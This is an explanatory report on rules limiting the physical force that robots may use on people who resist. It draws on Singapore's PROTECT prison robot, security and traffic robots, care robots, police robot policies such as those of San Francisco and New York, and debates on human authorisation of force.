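# Rules for the force a robot may use on a person who resists

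## Robots that meet resisting people today

Rules on robot force limit what a machine may physically do to a person who refuses, pulls away or fights. They draw on older rules, chiefly police and prison policies on the use of force, the law on restraining patients, and safety standards for machines that work close to people. The subject was largely hypothetical when robots worked behind fences in factories. Robots now patrol prisons, streets and car parks, where passers-by ignore or obstruct them, and care homes use machines to lift people who may not want to be lifted at that moment. Most of these robots have no way to make people comply, but a few do. The clearest example is a prison robot in Singapore that carries irritant spray.

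### Two refusals

In one case, a prisoner in an exercise yard is standing over another man. An officer in a control room uses a robot's loudspeaker to order the prisoner to step back. The prisoner hears the order and stays where he is. In another case, a robot in a nursing home slides an arm under a patient's shoulder to turn her onto her side, and she pushes the arm away.

Both people are resisting. Resistance is anything a person does, or refuses to do, that stops the robot or its operator from carrying out a task on or near them. The prisoner's resistance is passive, meaning only that he does not comply. The patient's is active, which covers pulling away and blocking. Resistance is assaultive when the person attacks another person, so attacking a robot does not count. A prisoner who kicks the robot may break it, but he injures nobody unless it topples onto a bystander. A kick at a human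 guard could injure the guard, and much police reasoning about force starts from the danger to the officer. With a robot, any such danger is to other people in the yard.

Force is any physical means of making a person do or stop doing something. Pushing and holding are force, and so are irritant spray and painful sound or light, which work without touch. Because the definition depends on purpose and sets no minimum pressure, a care robot can start using force without changing its motion. In the nursing home, the robot's arm presses on the patient's shoulder without using force while she accepts the turn. Once she has pushed the arm away, the same pressure counts as force because it is a way of overcoming her refusal. If the arm stays put and pins her, it is also restraint, which means holding a person, or using a device or drug, to limit their movement.

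De-escalation means using distance, time, words and changes in the surroundings to lower the need for force. In the yard, the officer might explain the order, call the other man indoors, or wait for a colleague whom the prisoner trusts. In the nursing home, the robot arm could let go and move back while a nurse asks the patient what hurts, and turning the patient may go well half an hour later.

When such measures fail, force must pass two tests. It must be necessary, meaning that no milder means would achieve the lawful aim. If the prisoner would probably move for an officer who walked up to him, spraying him is unnecessary, even though it is quicker and safer for the officer. Force must also be proportionate, meaning that the harm it risks does not outweigh the harm it prevents. Necessary force can still be disproportionate. If the patient rejects every other approach, holding her down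 is necessary to turn her this morning, but it is disproportionate if another hour on her back would do her little harm and a struggle could break a frail wrist.

Each action a robot takes is either remotely operated, meaning a human elsewhere controls it, or autonomous, meaning the robot selects it. One machine can do both at once, steering itself around a yard while an officer fires its spray. Authorisation is a decision by a named, accountable human to permit one particular use of force. A standing instruction to spray anyone who fights would not meet that definition, because nobody has looked at the particular fight.

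### PROTECT, the Singapore prison robot

The closest real counterpart to the yard case is PROTECT (Prisons RObot To Eradicate Conflicts and Threats), a robot that the Singapore Prison Service (2026) presented on 3 September 2026. The prison service developed it with HTX, the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which builds technology for Singapore's police, prisons and civil defence. The robot weighs 510 kg and is 157 cm tall, according to *Robots to be deployed to stop fights in Singapore prisons* (Mujibah, 2026).

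On patrol, PROTECT drives itself along predefined routes, using AI to detect and avoid obstacles. It streams live video and audio to officers at a Correctional Unit Control Centre, including from places the fixed cameras do not cover. An anti-tampering system alerts the officers if anyone interferes with the robot, and they can take control of it at any time.

When a fight or similar trouble comes to light, an officer at the control centre can send the robot to the scene, watch through its nearly 360-degree view and give orders over its two-way audio link. If the inmates do not obey lawful instructions, the officer may "where necessary" activate one of the robot's devices remotely. The prison service lists a Long-Range Acoustic Device, a light distraction device and irritant spray. The acoustic device is a powerful loudspeaker that projects sound in a narrow beam. It can carry a spoken order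 at low volume, which is de-escalation in the terms above, or cause pain at high volume, which is force.

PROTECT patrols autonomously, but officers operate its devices remotely, according to the prison service. Mujibah's article could be read to mean that the robot chooses its own targets, because it says that when an incident occurs the robot will issue a warning and then use its spray, which reaches 5 m, on non-compliant inmates for about 20 seconds before officers arrive. The same article, however, reports the prison service's statement that the robot is still in development and for now cannot detect situations and act on them by itself. *三台监狱巡逻监管机器人下月起试用 可远程喷刺激性喷雾应对冲突* (2026), in Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language daily, also describes officers activating the devices from a distance and remaining responsible for every decision. The words "for now" leave open a later version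 that detects a fight and responds by itself.

Remote operation leaves some problems unsolved. At the media demonstration, two officers played fighting inmates while an operator controlled the robot. Mujibah describes the robot barrelling through a plastic chair before it stopped and sprayed both men with water. A half-tonne machine can make people move by advancing on them, and when it does, the advance is already a use of force, even before the operator sprays anyone. The spray also hits both men in a fight, though one may only be defending himself. An officer on foot can pull one man away from the other, but an officer in the control centre can only talk to them and then use sound, light or chemicals.

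That gap affects necessity in two ways. The mildest physical step open to PROTECT's operator may be harsher than the mildest open to a guard in the yard, such as a hand on the arm, so the robot could raise the level of force. But the operator is in no danger and has less reason to rush, so the robot could also allow more time for talking. Which happens depends on the instructions to officers. The prison service refers to "established rules of engagement" and to progressive and proportionate responses, but its announcement does not set out the rules or name the irritant, which Mujibah calls pepper spray. The choice of irritant affects how much harm the robot could do. CNA, the Singapore broadcaster, earlier reported on SPEAR, a prison unit that was testing another robot with irritant spray and distracting light. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the unit had replaced pepper balls with lemongrass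 and menthol, which it considered milder and equally effective, because it did not want inmates coughing and sneezing.

The prison service faces a rise in assaults, from 54.4 per 10,000 inmates in 2024 to 76.7 in 2025 (about 41%), which it links to larger numbers of young offenders and remand prisoners. It planned a three-month trial from October 2026, with one robot at each of three institutions that it declined to name. An officer told Lianhe Zaobao that the robots would not patrol around the clock but would assist staff during yard sessions, when officers have to watch for threats while handling inmates' questions and requests. The service will decide on wider use after the trial, which was due to end around the turn of the year. No results had surfaced by early December 2026. The national assault rate alone would be a poor measure of success, because three robots can hardly change it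 in three months. It would be more useful to count how often inmates obeyed the spoken order and how often an officer went on to use a device.

### Robots that can only ask

Most robots now on patrol could do nothing more about the prisoner who refuses to move. VnExpress' *Singapore deploys police robots at Changi Airport for patrolling and ride-hailing* describes a contrasting HTX robot, Gibson, which patrols the airport. If someone comes too close and enters its "safety bubble", Gibson stops and sounds an alarm.

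China's traffic robots are more assertive but work within a similar limit. Popa (2026) reports in *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* that Hangzhou's traffic police put 15 of them on duty around the West Lake scenic area on 1 May 2026. The T2, from the local firm SUPCON Information, is 1.88 m tall, weighs 98 kg and rolls on wheels, according to Reuters' *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026). It spots riders without helmets, politely warns them and moves its arms in time with the traffic lights. It has no gun and no power of arrest. It stores a recording of any violation it sees and sends it to the traffic police's warning centre, where a person decides whether to act on it. Popa adds that Chinese policing law gives coercive powers to officers and not to equipment, so this arrangement also keeps the city within the law.

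NDTV's *No Guns, No Arrest Powers*, which carries a Reuters text, reports that the robots issued over 170,000 warnings and that helmetless riding and stop-line violations fell by 40%. If all 15 robots worked every day from May to late August, each gave about 100 warnings a day. The figures suggest that a tall, talking robot gets many people to correct small lapses, though some of the drop may be due to novelty after a well-publicised launch or to the human police working alongside. They are little evidence of how determined refusal is handled, and a robot can do nothing more on the spot about a rider who hears the warning and carries on.

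Other Chinese authorities plan to bring robots closer to people with a reason to resist. In Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, a traffic robot responds to violations with a sharp whistle and corrective gestures. The city also plans to have robots assist with drunk-driving checks, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang*. Drunk drivers are less likely than cyclists at a crossing to accept correction. A robot could assist by filming or carrying equipment without obstructing anyone, but its designers would then need to plan where it stands beside the car as carefully as what it says.

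The American record is longer, and most of the known deployments have ended. Proof News, a nonprofit outlet that investigates the social effects of AI, found at least 21 security robot deployments in the United States since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended, and published the count with 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. The reporters contacted contract holders and searched news articles, so the totals are minimums. The totals count contracts and don't measure how often anyone resisted a robot. Deployments generally ended for mundane reasons. San Antonio's airport tried a Knightscope robot for a month in 2024 and found that it had trouble with badge scanning, communication and navigation. Salem, Oregon, switched off three Daxbots in a parking garage after a three-month pilot, citing a lack of further funding.

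The best-documented case is in Dublin, Ohio. *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* (Vugrincic, 2026) covers the city's Knightscope robot from its first patrol of a parking garage on 25 July 2025 to the end of the programme on 12 May 2026. In almost ten months, the robot identified no criminal incidents, issued no tickets and helped with no arrests. The city had paid $128,080 for two robots, one of which it never deployed, and expected $60,532 back, for a net cost of $67,548. The Futurism writer Frank Landymore describes the model, a K5, as a little over five feet tall, some 400 pounds (about 180 kg) and without limbs. Nothing in the record suggests that anyone resisted the robot, so the absence of arrests is weak evidence about how robots handle resistance.

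On a campus in Tempe, Arizona, a Daxbot demanded that an onlooker "leave the premises", and the onlooker outwitted it. A visitor named Adam Pioth posted a video of the encounter, which reached a national television comedy show. Pioth later noticed that the robots no longer shouted that he was trespassing. They would stop, look at him and go on slowly. Nobody was hurt, so the outcome was good for safety, but the robot failed at enforcement because it gave an order that neither it nor anyone nearby was ready to back up. Sheila Sparks, whose family runs a company near Columbus that supplies human guards, told Proof News that calming a tense situation takes a human touch and that "a robot can't do that". She has a business interest in that view, but the Tempe video is at least consistent with it.

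Robots with no means of force can still hurt people. In 2016 a Knightscope robot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley rolled over the foot of a 16-month-old boy. The company apologised and said that the robot had veered to avoid the child, who ran backwards into it. The robot was not being used to make him do anything, so the contact was an accident and not a use of force. Limits on deliberate force do not prevent accidental collisions with heavy robots, so collisions need separate limits.

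Knightscope has since moved towards putting people back into the service. It bought a guard firm, Event Risk, in 2026, and its chief executive, William Santana Li, told Proof News that the combination of technology and people "can be very powerful". In Knightscope's description of the new service, a human supervisor has the authority to escalate and is named in the incident record, while licensed guards on site handle the physical response. This is close to authorisation as defined above, though practice may differ from the description.

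Police departments also use robots under closer human control. Bomb squads have relied on ground robots since the 1980s, according to Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025), and police and other customers worldwide operate roughly 2,000 of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots. New York's police department returned its leased robot dog in 2021 after a public outcry, largely over surveillance. Some places ban weapons on police robots and others allow them under conditions, but police have mostly used these robots to look, listen and talk.

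### Humanoids with the strength to intervene

Several governments are interested in humanoid robots for settings where people resist. Unlike a wheeled robot that can only record a refusal on camera, a humanoid with arms can take hold of someone.

US interest in using humanoid robots for border patrol is at an early stage, and any contract is some way off. Wilkins (2026), in *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border*, cites a Fox News report that department officials have attended at least one presentation by Foundation, a humanoid robotics company. Its founder, Sankaet Pathak, envisions humanoids filling the gaps between watchtowers and drones on the border with Mexico. The company has already sent two of its Phantom Mk-I robots to the front in Ukraine, apparently for reconnaissance. A border patrol would put the same sort of machine among civilians,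 some of them children, many of whom have strong reasons to keep walking. A contract would have to settle whether the robot may only report their position or may also stand in their way, which is a use of force because the robot is using its body to stop them.

Singapore's plans are firmer. It plans for humanoid robots to work alongside officers in real operations by 2028, according to Sun (2026), *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028*. The minister Edwin Tong announced this on 30 September 2026 at the opening of a humanoid robotics centre with some $100 million in funding. Possible tasks include working with hazardous materials, investigating after explosions, searching prison cells and checking prison yards. Tong said the robots would support officers, not replace them, and that humans would still do the work that calls for empathy and judgment.

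A yard check may involve no people. A cell search is harder to separate from the use of force, because the prisoner may have something to hide and may be standing in the doorway. Under Tong's division of labour, moving him aside is a human task, so the robot would need to recognise that the search has become a confrontation, stop, and wait for an officer. The centre's mock prison cell, built for training and testing, would be a sensible place to rehearse this. The centre also plans AI agents that complete missions of several steps and recover from failures. Recovering from failure is useful when a drawer sticks, but it would be dangerous if the software handled a person's refusal the same way.

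On 21 October 2026 the Chinese manufacturer Unitree released a video of its H2-X "Kung Fu Legend: Guardian" robot. Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X 'Kung Fu Legend Guardian'* (2026) describes staged scenes in which the robot shields a person from an attack, lifts the front of a car and responds to a simulated traffic accident. Unitree gives a maximum operating time of three hours for the standard H2 and eight for the H2-X, but the eight-hour figure is for standing. The H2, on which the H2-X is based, is 71 inches (180 cm) tall and weighs about 155 pounds (70 kg), according to Landymore's *Unitree Unveils Fearsome Bodyguard Robot* (2026).

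In one scene the robot dives to save a child, played by a dummy, from a slowly moving car, and the impact sends the dummy flying onto the pavement. Landymore comments that a real child would risk brain damage. The rescue is a useful test of the definitions because the force was for the child's own benefit. The robot presumably had to act fast, so the force was arguably necessary, although a robot that can lift a car might have found a gentler way to deal with a slow one. The rescue fails on proportionality despite its good purpose, because a blow that throws a child onto a hard surface may do more damage than the bumper would have done.

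Free Press Journal's *'Please Use The Robot Safely & In A Friendly Manner'* (2026), whose title is Unitree's own request to users, notes that the company has not disclosed whether the scenes were autonomous, teleoperated or pre-programmed, or announced a price or sales plans. It is therefore unknown whether the robot chose any of these movements. The video shows that the hardware can strike and lift hard enough to injure, but not whether the robot can judge when to do either. The concern extends beyond this prototype. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, says the company has produced roughly 10,000 to 20,000 units of the smaller G1 since May 2024, and Landymore points to videos in which one G1 kicks a child in the chest and another robot hits a person in the nose.

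### Care robots

Care robots have to touch people to do their work, and a person who resists may be in pain, frightened or confused. The machines in regular use are simpler than the nursing-home robot imagined above, and a person usually operates them. Fuji Corporation in Japan sells care homes a transfer aid called Hug. The resident leans forward onto a padded support, and a carer presses a button to raise them from a bed or chair. Obi, a feeding arm sold in the United States since 2016, scoops food from a divided plate and brings it to the diner's mouth when they press a switch.

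An Obi user who has had enough can stop pressing, but a resident in a transfer aid depends on the carer, who holds the button, to notice a stiffened arm or a protest and let go. If the carer keeps pressing, the lift becomes force under remote or direct human control.

Robots that take hold of a person with their own arms have been used mostly in laboratories. In 2015, the Japanese research institute RIKEN and the company Sumitomo Riko showed Robear, a 140 kg robot that could lift a person out of bed and into a wheelchair. It remained experimental. Shigeki Sugano's group at Waseda University in Tokyo has built AIREC, a humanoid of about 150 kg. In a demonstration in early 2025, it put its hands on the knee and shoulder of a man lying down and rolled him onto his side, as carers do to change a nappy or prevent pressure sores. Sugano expected such robots to be ready for care work around 2030.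 University groups have also tested robot arms for washing and dressing, having them wipe a volunteer's arm or draw a sleeve over it under supervision.

These prototypes were at this stage in early 2025, and some may have advanced since. The case of a patient pushing a robot's arm away is still mostly in the future, but the case of a prisoner ignoring a robot's loudspeaker already arises in current operations. AIREC's demonstration showed almost exactly the turn in the nursing-home case, except that the man being turned was willing.

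| Machine | Setting | Means of force | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTECT | Singapore prison yards; three-month trial planned from October 2026 | Loud sound, distracting light, irritant spray reaching 5 m | An officer activates each device remotely; the robot steers itself on patrol |
| T2 traffic robot | Hangzhou streets | None; spoken warnings and arm signals | The robot issues warnings; a human decides on enforcement |
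| Knightscope K5 | US car parks and other public sites | None; its weight can injure by accident | Human guards or police |
| Daxbot | Tempe campus and Salem parking garage, both ended | None; spoken orders in Tempe, recording in Salem | In Salem, police received the data |
| Foundation humanoid | Proposed for the US–Mexico border | Unsettled | Unsettled; no contract |
| Home Team humanoids | Singapore prisons and emergency services, by 2028 | None announced | Officers, under the minister's plan |
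| Unitree H2-X | Promotional video | Strikes, pushes and lifting | Undisclosed |
| Hug transfer aid | Care homes | Lifting, if the resident refuses | The carer at the button |
| Obi feeding arm | Homes and care facilities | None while the diner holds the switch | The diner |
| AIREC | University laboratory | Arms able to turn a person over | Researchers running the demonstration |

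## Deciding whether a robot may use force at all

PROTECT carries irritant spray, while New York's police robots carry no weapon. This difference is due more to decisions by the agencies that run them than to hardware limits. An agency or legislature can forbid robots to use any force, allow force when a human authorises each use, or let the robot select force itself. Almost all the published argument concerns police, and it applies only partly to guards, carers and householders, who have fewer powers.

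### No force of any kind

The broadest proposal comes from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), where Jay Stanley is a senior policy analyst. Stanley (2022) would forbid police to arm any robot, including a drone, for use against people. He would also forbid robots to use any force against people, "including pushing, nudging, or pressing them", so even an unarmed robot could not push through a crowd. Bomb-disposal robots could stay in service.

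A rule about weapons alone would be too narrow. In 2024, according to Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots*, police in Lubbock, Texas, used a robot to spray tear gas into a room where a suspect had barricaded himself. When he fled, the operators drove the robot on top of him and pinned him down. A ban on armed robots would have prevented the use of gas but not the pinning, which relied only on the robot's weight.

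Stanley (2016), in *The Use of Killer Robots By Police*, accepted that police might properly kill by remote control in "certain extraordinary situations" where the law already justified lethal force. By 2022 he was less permissive. He regarded such situations as a small part of all police use of force, much of it unjustified and very little of it prosecuted, and he did not expect armed robots to stay limited to them. His later argument is about how institutions behave, so it could be right even if an armed robot would do some good in a rare case.

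The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, supports a moratorium, meaning a ban that could be reviewed later. Max Isaacs, its director of technology law and policy, told Governing that weaponised robots might one day be appropriate but that "the evidence isn't there". The group's framework rules out both lethal and non-lethal force and allows physical contact only in certain circumstances, such as protecting someone during a search and rescue. A robot dragging an unconscious person out of a fire would qualify. If the person wakes, panics and fights the robot, the dragging becomes force as defined earlier, but the exception would presumably still apply because the purpose is protective. Stanley's proposal has no rescue exception, although its ban on force "against people" might not cover rescue.

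Among official policies, New York's comes closest to a full ban. The NYPD's *Remote Controlled Robots* (4 February 2026) covers Digidog (its Boston Dynamics robot dog), PackBot and Avatar. A trained operator at the scene controls each one by hand. The policy prohibits weapons, any "offensive or enforcement actions", routine patrol, crowd control and "immobilizing a vehicle or suspect", so the Lubbock pinning would have broken its rules. It also prohibits using the robots for personal care, health care or transporting people, which leaves it unclear whether one may drag a casualty to safety, although search and rescue is a listed use.

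The NYPD's ban is a matter of policy rather than a physical limit, since PackBot's arm can lift 44 pounds (20 kg) and could hold a person's wrist. The department wrote this separate policy to comply with a 2025 city law on disclosing surveillance technology, which requires it to publish an addendum if it adds new uses. The department says it keeps no video from the robots, so if an operator did pin someone, there would be no robot footage to help establish what happened.

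### Force that a human authorises

People made every decision in the best-known case of robot force in American policing. In July 2016 Micah Johnson shot five Dallas police officers dead and wounded several other people. After negotiations failed, police fixed a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove the robot to him and detonated the explosive, killing him. *Policing Police Robots* (Joh, 2016) calls this the first deliberate American police use of a robot armed with deadly force. The police chief, David Brown, said that "other options would have exposed our officers to grave danger", according to Built In's *Are Police Robots the Future of Law Enforcement?*. A grand jury later found the killing justified.

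One expert comment, published by the Future of Life Institute, equates the legal responsibility with that of a sniper who pulls a trigger. Dallas was therefore an easy case on accountability but a harder one on necessity. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva points out that a robot able to deliver a lethal attack can usually deliver tear gas or a stun grenade too. Brown compared the bomb with sending officers in, but a full test of necessity would also compare it with everything else the robot could have carried.

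San Francisco tried to write a rule for such cases in advance. On 29 November 2022 its Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots as a "deadly force option", as Police Magazine's *San Francisco Police Can Now Use Robots for Potentially Deadly Force* (2022) reported. The police department owned 17 robots, 12 of which worked, according to The Western Journal's *Police Robots Authorized to Kill?*.

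The police draft allowed a robot to use deadly force only when the risk of death to the public or officers was imminent and outweighed any other force option available. This wording blurs two tests, because it weighs the danger against the alternatives without requiring officers to consider whether a milder one would work. The supervisors' amendments partly fixed this by requiring officers to first try other force or de-escalation, or conclude that these would fail. The amendments also allowed only a few senior officers to give approval. Even so, the police said in their statement that an explosive charge "may be considered an intermediate force option", while acknowledging that it could kill. Classifying explosives this way could let the department avoid the limit on deadly force.

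A week later, on 6 December, the board reversed itself after public protest and barred police from using robots for deadly force. One supervisor, Gordon Mar, said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). The reversal did not restrict less-lethal force. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued in 2026 that bans should go further than San Francisco's and cover drones as well as ground robots, and pepper spray, Tasers, rubber bullets and ramming as well as deadly force.

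| Rule | Kill with a bomb? | Spray tear gas? | Pin a suspect? | Touch someone to rescue them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU proposal | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Policing Project framework | No | No | No | Yes |
| NYPD policy, February 2026 | No | No | No | Unclear |
| San Francisco's December 2022 ban | No | Outside the ban | Outside the ban, unless deadly | Outside the ban |

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, defended human-authorised force in 2024 when he vetoed a bill against weaponised robots, saying that police sometimes need "remotely operated robots to deploy less-lethal force". In *Regulating Police Robots*, the legal scholars Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari see a strong case for never arming police robots, but they set out conditions for places that do. Operators would have strong duties to de-escalate. The weapon would stay locked until a supervisor approved its use and certified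 that it met the guidelines, and an independent, public review would follow every use. The scholars also suggest that lawmakers consider allowing robot force only as a less lethal substitute for lethal force.

PROTECT fits this model if officers decide on each activation, as the prison service describes. The model also fits the drones that a private company, Campus Guardian Angel, is installing in American schools to stop gunmen. At Deltona High School in Florida, remote pilots can use sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, and the company aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds, according to *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026). Staff can summon the drones with portable alert buttons, and the response team can talk directly to a teacher who has pressed one (Education Week, 2026).

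The company's founders told WABE (2026), an Atlanta public radio station, that its drones can "degrade or incapacitate a shooter within seconds". EFF counters that the drones in the online demonstrations crash into stationary mannequins. A real gunman might fire at the drone and hit the pupils fleeing behind it.

### Force the robot selects

Few people argue openly for police robots that choose force themselves. Isaacs and colleagues call lethal autonomous weapons in policing a "non-starter". Joh thinks it makes sense to ban police robots that decide to use weapons without human input until there are policies on control, security and accountability. She also quotes a vice president of iRobot, which had partnered with Taser, as saying there was "no way" the company would let a robot use force on its own. None of the official policies above permits a robot to make that decision.

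The arguments for letting a robot decide on its own to use force are that some attacks end before a human can assess a video feed, and that a robot does not fire out of fear or anger. Joh takes both arguments seriously, though the first comes mainly from warfare, where a robot may have to respond within fractions of a second. Police robots seldom have to respond that quickly unless someone other than the robot is under attack.

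Partial autonomy is less controversial. *Accountability*, part of the Policing Project's framework, has human operators decide where a robot goes and how it interacts with people, but lets the robot avoid obstacles by itself. The system logs the operators' commands automatically. An officer could therefore send a robot across a yard and let it steer around a bench, but the robot could not decide to block a prisoner's path.

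### Laws on armed robots

American law treats drones and ground robots differently. A 2018 federal statute prohibits weapons on drones unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) permits them. In 2023 Isaacs and colleagues counted seven states that had legislated on weaponised drones and found little regulation of ground robots. The FAA generally does not regulate flight inside buildings, so the federal ban may not apply to a drone that stays in a school corridor.

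Attempts to close the gap for ground robots have met resistance. A Massachusetts bill against weaponised robots failed in the 2023–2024 session, although Boston Dynamics and the state's ACLU chapter backed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill. In early 2025, a New York state bill would have gone further and prohibited even unarmed police robots that "may potentially cause injury". Read literally, that wording could cover any robot heavy enough to injure someone. In New York City, Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) supported a bill to stop the city's police from "using or threatening to use" armed robots.

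EFF judged in 2026 that whether police arm drones depends more on companies' ethical commitments than on law. Such commitments can change. Skydio, a large supplier of police drones, had led people to believe it would stop the military from arming its products, but its chief executive, Adam Bry, has since called that kind of restriction "misguided".

Florida, by contrast, has put public money into armed drones. It approved $557,000 for the school programme in 2025 and another $564,500 in its 2026–27 budget, according to News4JAX's *Florida approves $564K for school‑safety drone program; state spending tops $1M* (2026). CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026) reported that by July 2026, schools in three states were due to receive such drones.

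### A robot has no life to defend

Police may use force partly because suspects endanger them. Much of the case against robot force starts from the fact that an attack on a remotely operated robot puts no officer in danger. Isaacs and colleagues conclude that shooting at a police robot hardly justifies using force against the shooter. Reuben Brewer, who invented a robot for roadside stops, made the same point about motorists who damage it, saying "it's only money to replace".

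As Joh summarises American law, police may use deadly force against someone who threatens serious physical harm "either to the officer or to others". A robot has no life to protect, which removes self-defence as a ground for force but leaves defence of other people. A man shooting at a robot in an empty car park endangers nobody, but in a school corridor he endangers anyone behind it.

It should also reduce the benefit of the doubt that operators receive. When American courts judge whether an officer's force was reasonable, a test the next section covers, they allow for split-second decisions made under stress. An operator in a quiet control room has a weaker claim to that allowance.

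Isaacs and colleagues extend the point to police powers generally. Rules that constrain police, such as the need for a warrant, should usually apply to robots too, because an unjustified search harms the person just as much when a machine does it. But rules that empower police need a new justification, because many exist to protect officers. For example, an officer may pat down a suspect for weapons to stay safe, but a robot doesn't need that protection.

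After Dallas, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned against writing a special set of rules for each new tool. Its position is closer than it looks to the view that robots need their own rules, because a single general rule, that danger to people may justify force, already gives a robot's operator fewer grounds for force than an officer on foot, who may also be in danger.

### Distance, haste and overuse

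Manufacturers argue nearly the opposite, that keeping officers at a distance should reduce force. Sean Bielat, a former chief executive of Endeavor Robotics, said that an officer who enters a room with an armed adversary "has no choice except to shoot", whereas time and space could reduce casualties. He had a commercial interest in robots, but the mechanism is plausible. In 2016, a robot with a claw took a gun from a suspect in Los Angeles County. Isaacs and colleagues add that remote operators can hold their fire when a situation is ambiguous, and may be able to use a Taser where an officer on foot would be too far away.

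The argument that distance lets police use less force assumes that fear and haste cause some of the force they use now, that distance removes both, and that operators will use the extra time to talk or wait. The first two assumptions seem sound when the officer is the one in danger. They fail when a gunman is shooting pupils, because distance does not slow him down, which is why the school-drone company aims for a 15-second response. Whether operators use any extra time to talk or wait depends on their training and supervision, not on the robot.

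Critics reply that police will use force more often when it is easy and poses no risk to them. Stanley thinks the danger is greater with less-lethal weapons, because police see less at stake and may use them in confusing scenes such as riots. A remote operator also has a narrower view than an officer at the scene. EFF had earlier warned that remote officers may perceive less and feel less empathy. Isaacs and colleagues quote a military drone pilot who compared the job to a video game. They also note that when several people share a decision, each may feel less responsible, or calmer people may restrain the others, and they call for more research.

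Police have used robots for force too rarely to provide rates that would support either the claim that robots reduce force or the claim that they lead to its overuse. Both claims are predictions from incentives, and both may be right about different incidents. When police face a barricaded gunman, the alternative is often officers with rifles, so a robot carrying gas could lower the level of force. When someone only refuses to leave a bench, a robot with spray could raise it, as PROTECT might in a prison yard.

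A robot's use of force is most usefully compared with what would have happened without the robot. One suggestion applies this comparison directly by letting robots use force only in place of lethal force. This rule is easy to abuse because an officer can say afterwards that the only alternative was to shoot, and nobody can rerun the incident to check.

### Whether a machine can judge

*Hands up, Don't Shoot!* (Asaro, 2016) examines robots that would use violent or lethal force on people under the rules that govern police. In a related paper, *Will #BlackLivesMatter to RoboCop?*, Asaro asks whether foreseeable machines could meet the legal and moral requirements for such force, and how automation might affect racial discrimination in police violence. He objects to autonomous force on the grounds that a machine cannot judge whether force is reasonable.

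The objection has a factual premise and a moral one. The factual premise is that the judgment depends on things a machine cannot reliably work out. A camera system might recognise raised hands, but it is harder to tell whether a man reaching into his coat is about to shoot or looking for his papers, and whether he understood the order. AI systems have become much better at interpreting scenes and speech since 2016, so this premise needs testing against current machines. The moral premise is that someone must be answerable for the decision, and better performance alone would not settle that.

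American law makes it hard in practice to hold officials answerable. The doctrine of qualified immunity shields them from liability unless they have violated a right that earlier cases clearly established. Isaacs and colleagues expect serious harms to go without redress because autonomous weapons are new.

Having a human authorise each use of force answers Asaro's objection only if that person actually judges, which requires an independent view of the scene and enough time to refuse. Joh warns that a person in the loop may add little if nobody can see how the robot reached its conclusion. If the robot's software flags a man as an attacker and an officer has two seconds to approve the spray, the officer is mostly approving the software's classification. An officer who watched the fight begin and can still see both men can better answer for the choice.

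### Pushing someone away to protect the robot

A robot that people kick, tip over or crowd might seem entitled to a gentle shove. Yonezawa, Yamazoe and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Prototyping of Avoidance Behaviors Triggered by a User's Physical Approach*, built a small robot arm that retreats, pushes or makes a strike-like movement when someone comes too close. An ultrasonic sensor measures the distance, and software converts it into a number the researchers call "dislike". Ten times a second the software adds the latest value, n, to a fading running total, s:

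sₜ = nₜ + c·sₜ₋₁

The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old total remains each time. In one example c is 0.7, and a hand held 30 cm away adds about 0.25 each time, so the total would level off at 0.25 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or about 0.83. For a user labelled a "friend", the threshold is 0.75, and the arm reacts after 0.7 seconds to a hand at 30 cm and after 0.3 seconds to one at 10 cm. For an "acquaintance" the threshold is 2.0, so a hand at 30 cm never triggers a reaction. A "dominance" setting determines whether the arm retreats, pushes or mimes a blow.

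The paper describes a working prototype but reports no trial with users. The prototype is meant to make a robot seem more lifelike, and the researchers require that any contact be painless. They also warn that rejection by a familiar robot could distress someone. But the design has a basic flaw as a guide to when robots may use force, because distance triggers the push. The robot would push a resident who reaches out to steady herself just as it would push a vandal.

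The robot itself chooses the force in such a push, because nobody can authorise a particular push within 0.7 seconds. The push is also rarely necessary, because a mobile robot can usually back away, sound an alarm or accept the damage. The arm's low-dominance setting, which makes it retreat, would be enough in most cases.

Joh concludes that if the law treats robots merely as property, they should not be allowed to defend themselves against people. She then tentatively suggests an exception in which a robot uses proportionate, non-lethal force to avoid destruction, with a human authorising it. That exception has some merit, since the law often allows owners to use modest force to protect their belongings. But an owner who grabs a vandal's arm has seen what the vandal is doing, and in many places must first ask him to stop if there is time. The person may also have had a right to push the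 robot, for instance because it was touching them against their will. Fines and compensation can deal with vandalism afterwards.

Whether a robot may use force depends partly on whether damage to the robot would hurt someone. If a visitor pulls at a robot that is holding a patient in the air, staff may need to keep the visitor back. The robot should hold still or lower the patient safely, and any force would be to protect the patient.

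### Whose powers the robot borrows

A robot has no legal powers of its own, so any right to use force must come from the person or organisation operating it. Police have the widest powers to use force, including to make an arrest or overcome unlawful resistance to one. Prison officers have comparable powers inside their institutions. The details below vary by country and state, but the general pattern is common.

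Private guards usually have little more power than other citizens. They may defend themselves and others, and in some circumstances detain an offender until police arrive. When acting for a property owner, they can tell people to leave and may be able to use modest force to remove a trespasser. Buying a robot with police-grade spray does not give a guard company police powers. The school-drone pilots are in a similar position. Unless the law gives them special status, their best justification for using force is that they are defending pupils and staff, which would not cover spraying a pupil who refuses to leave a classroom.

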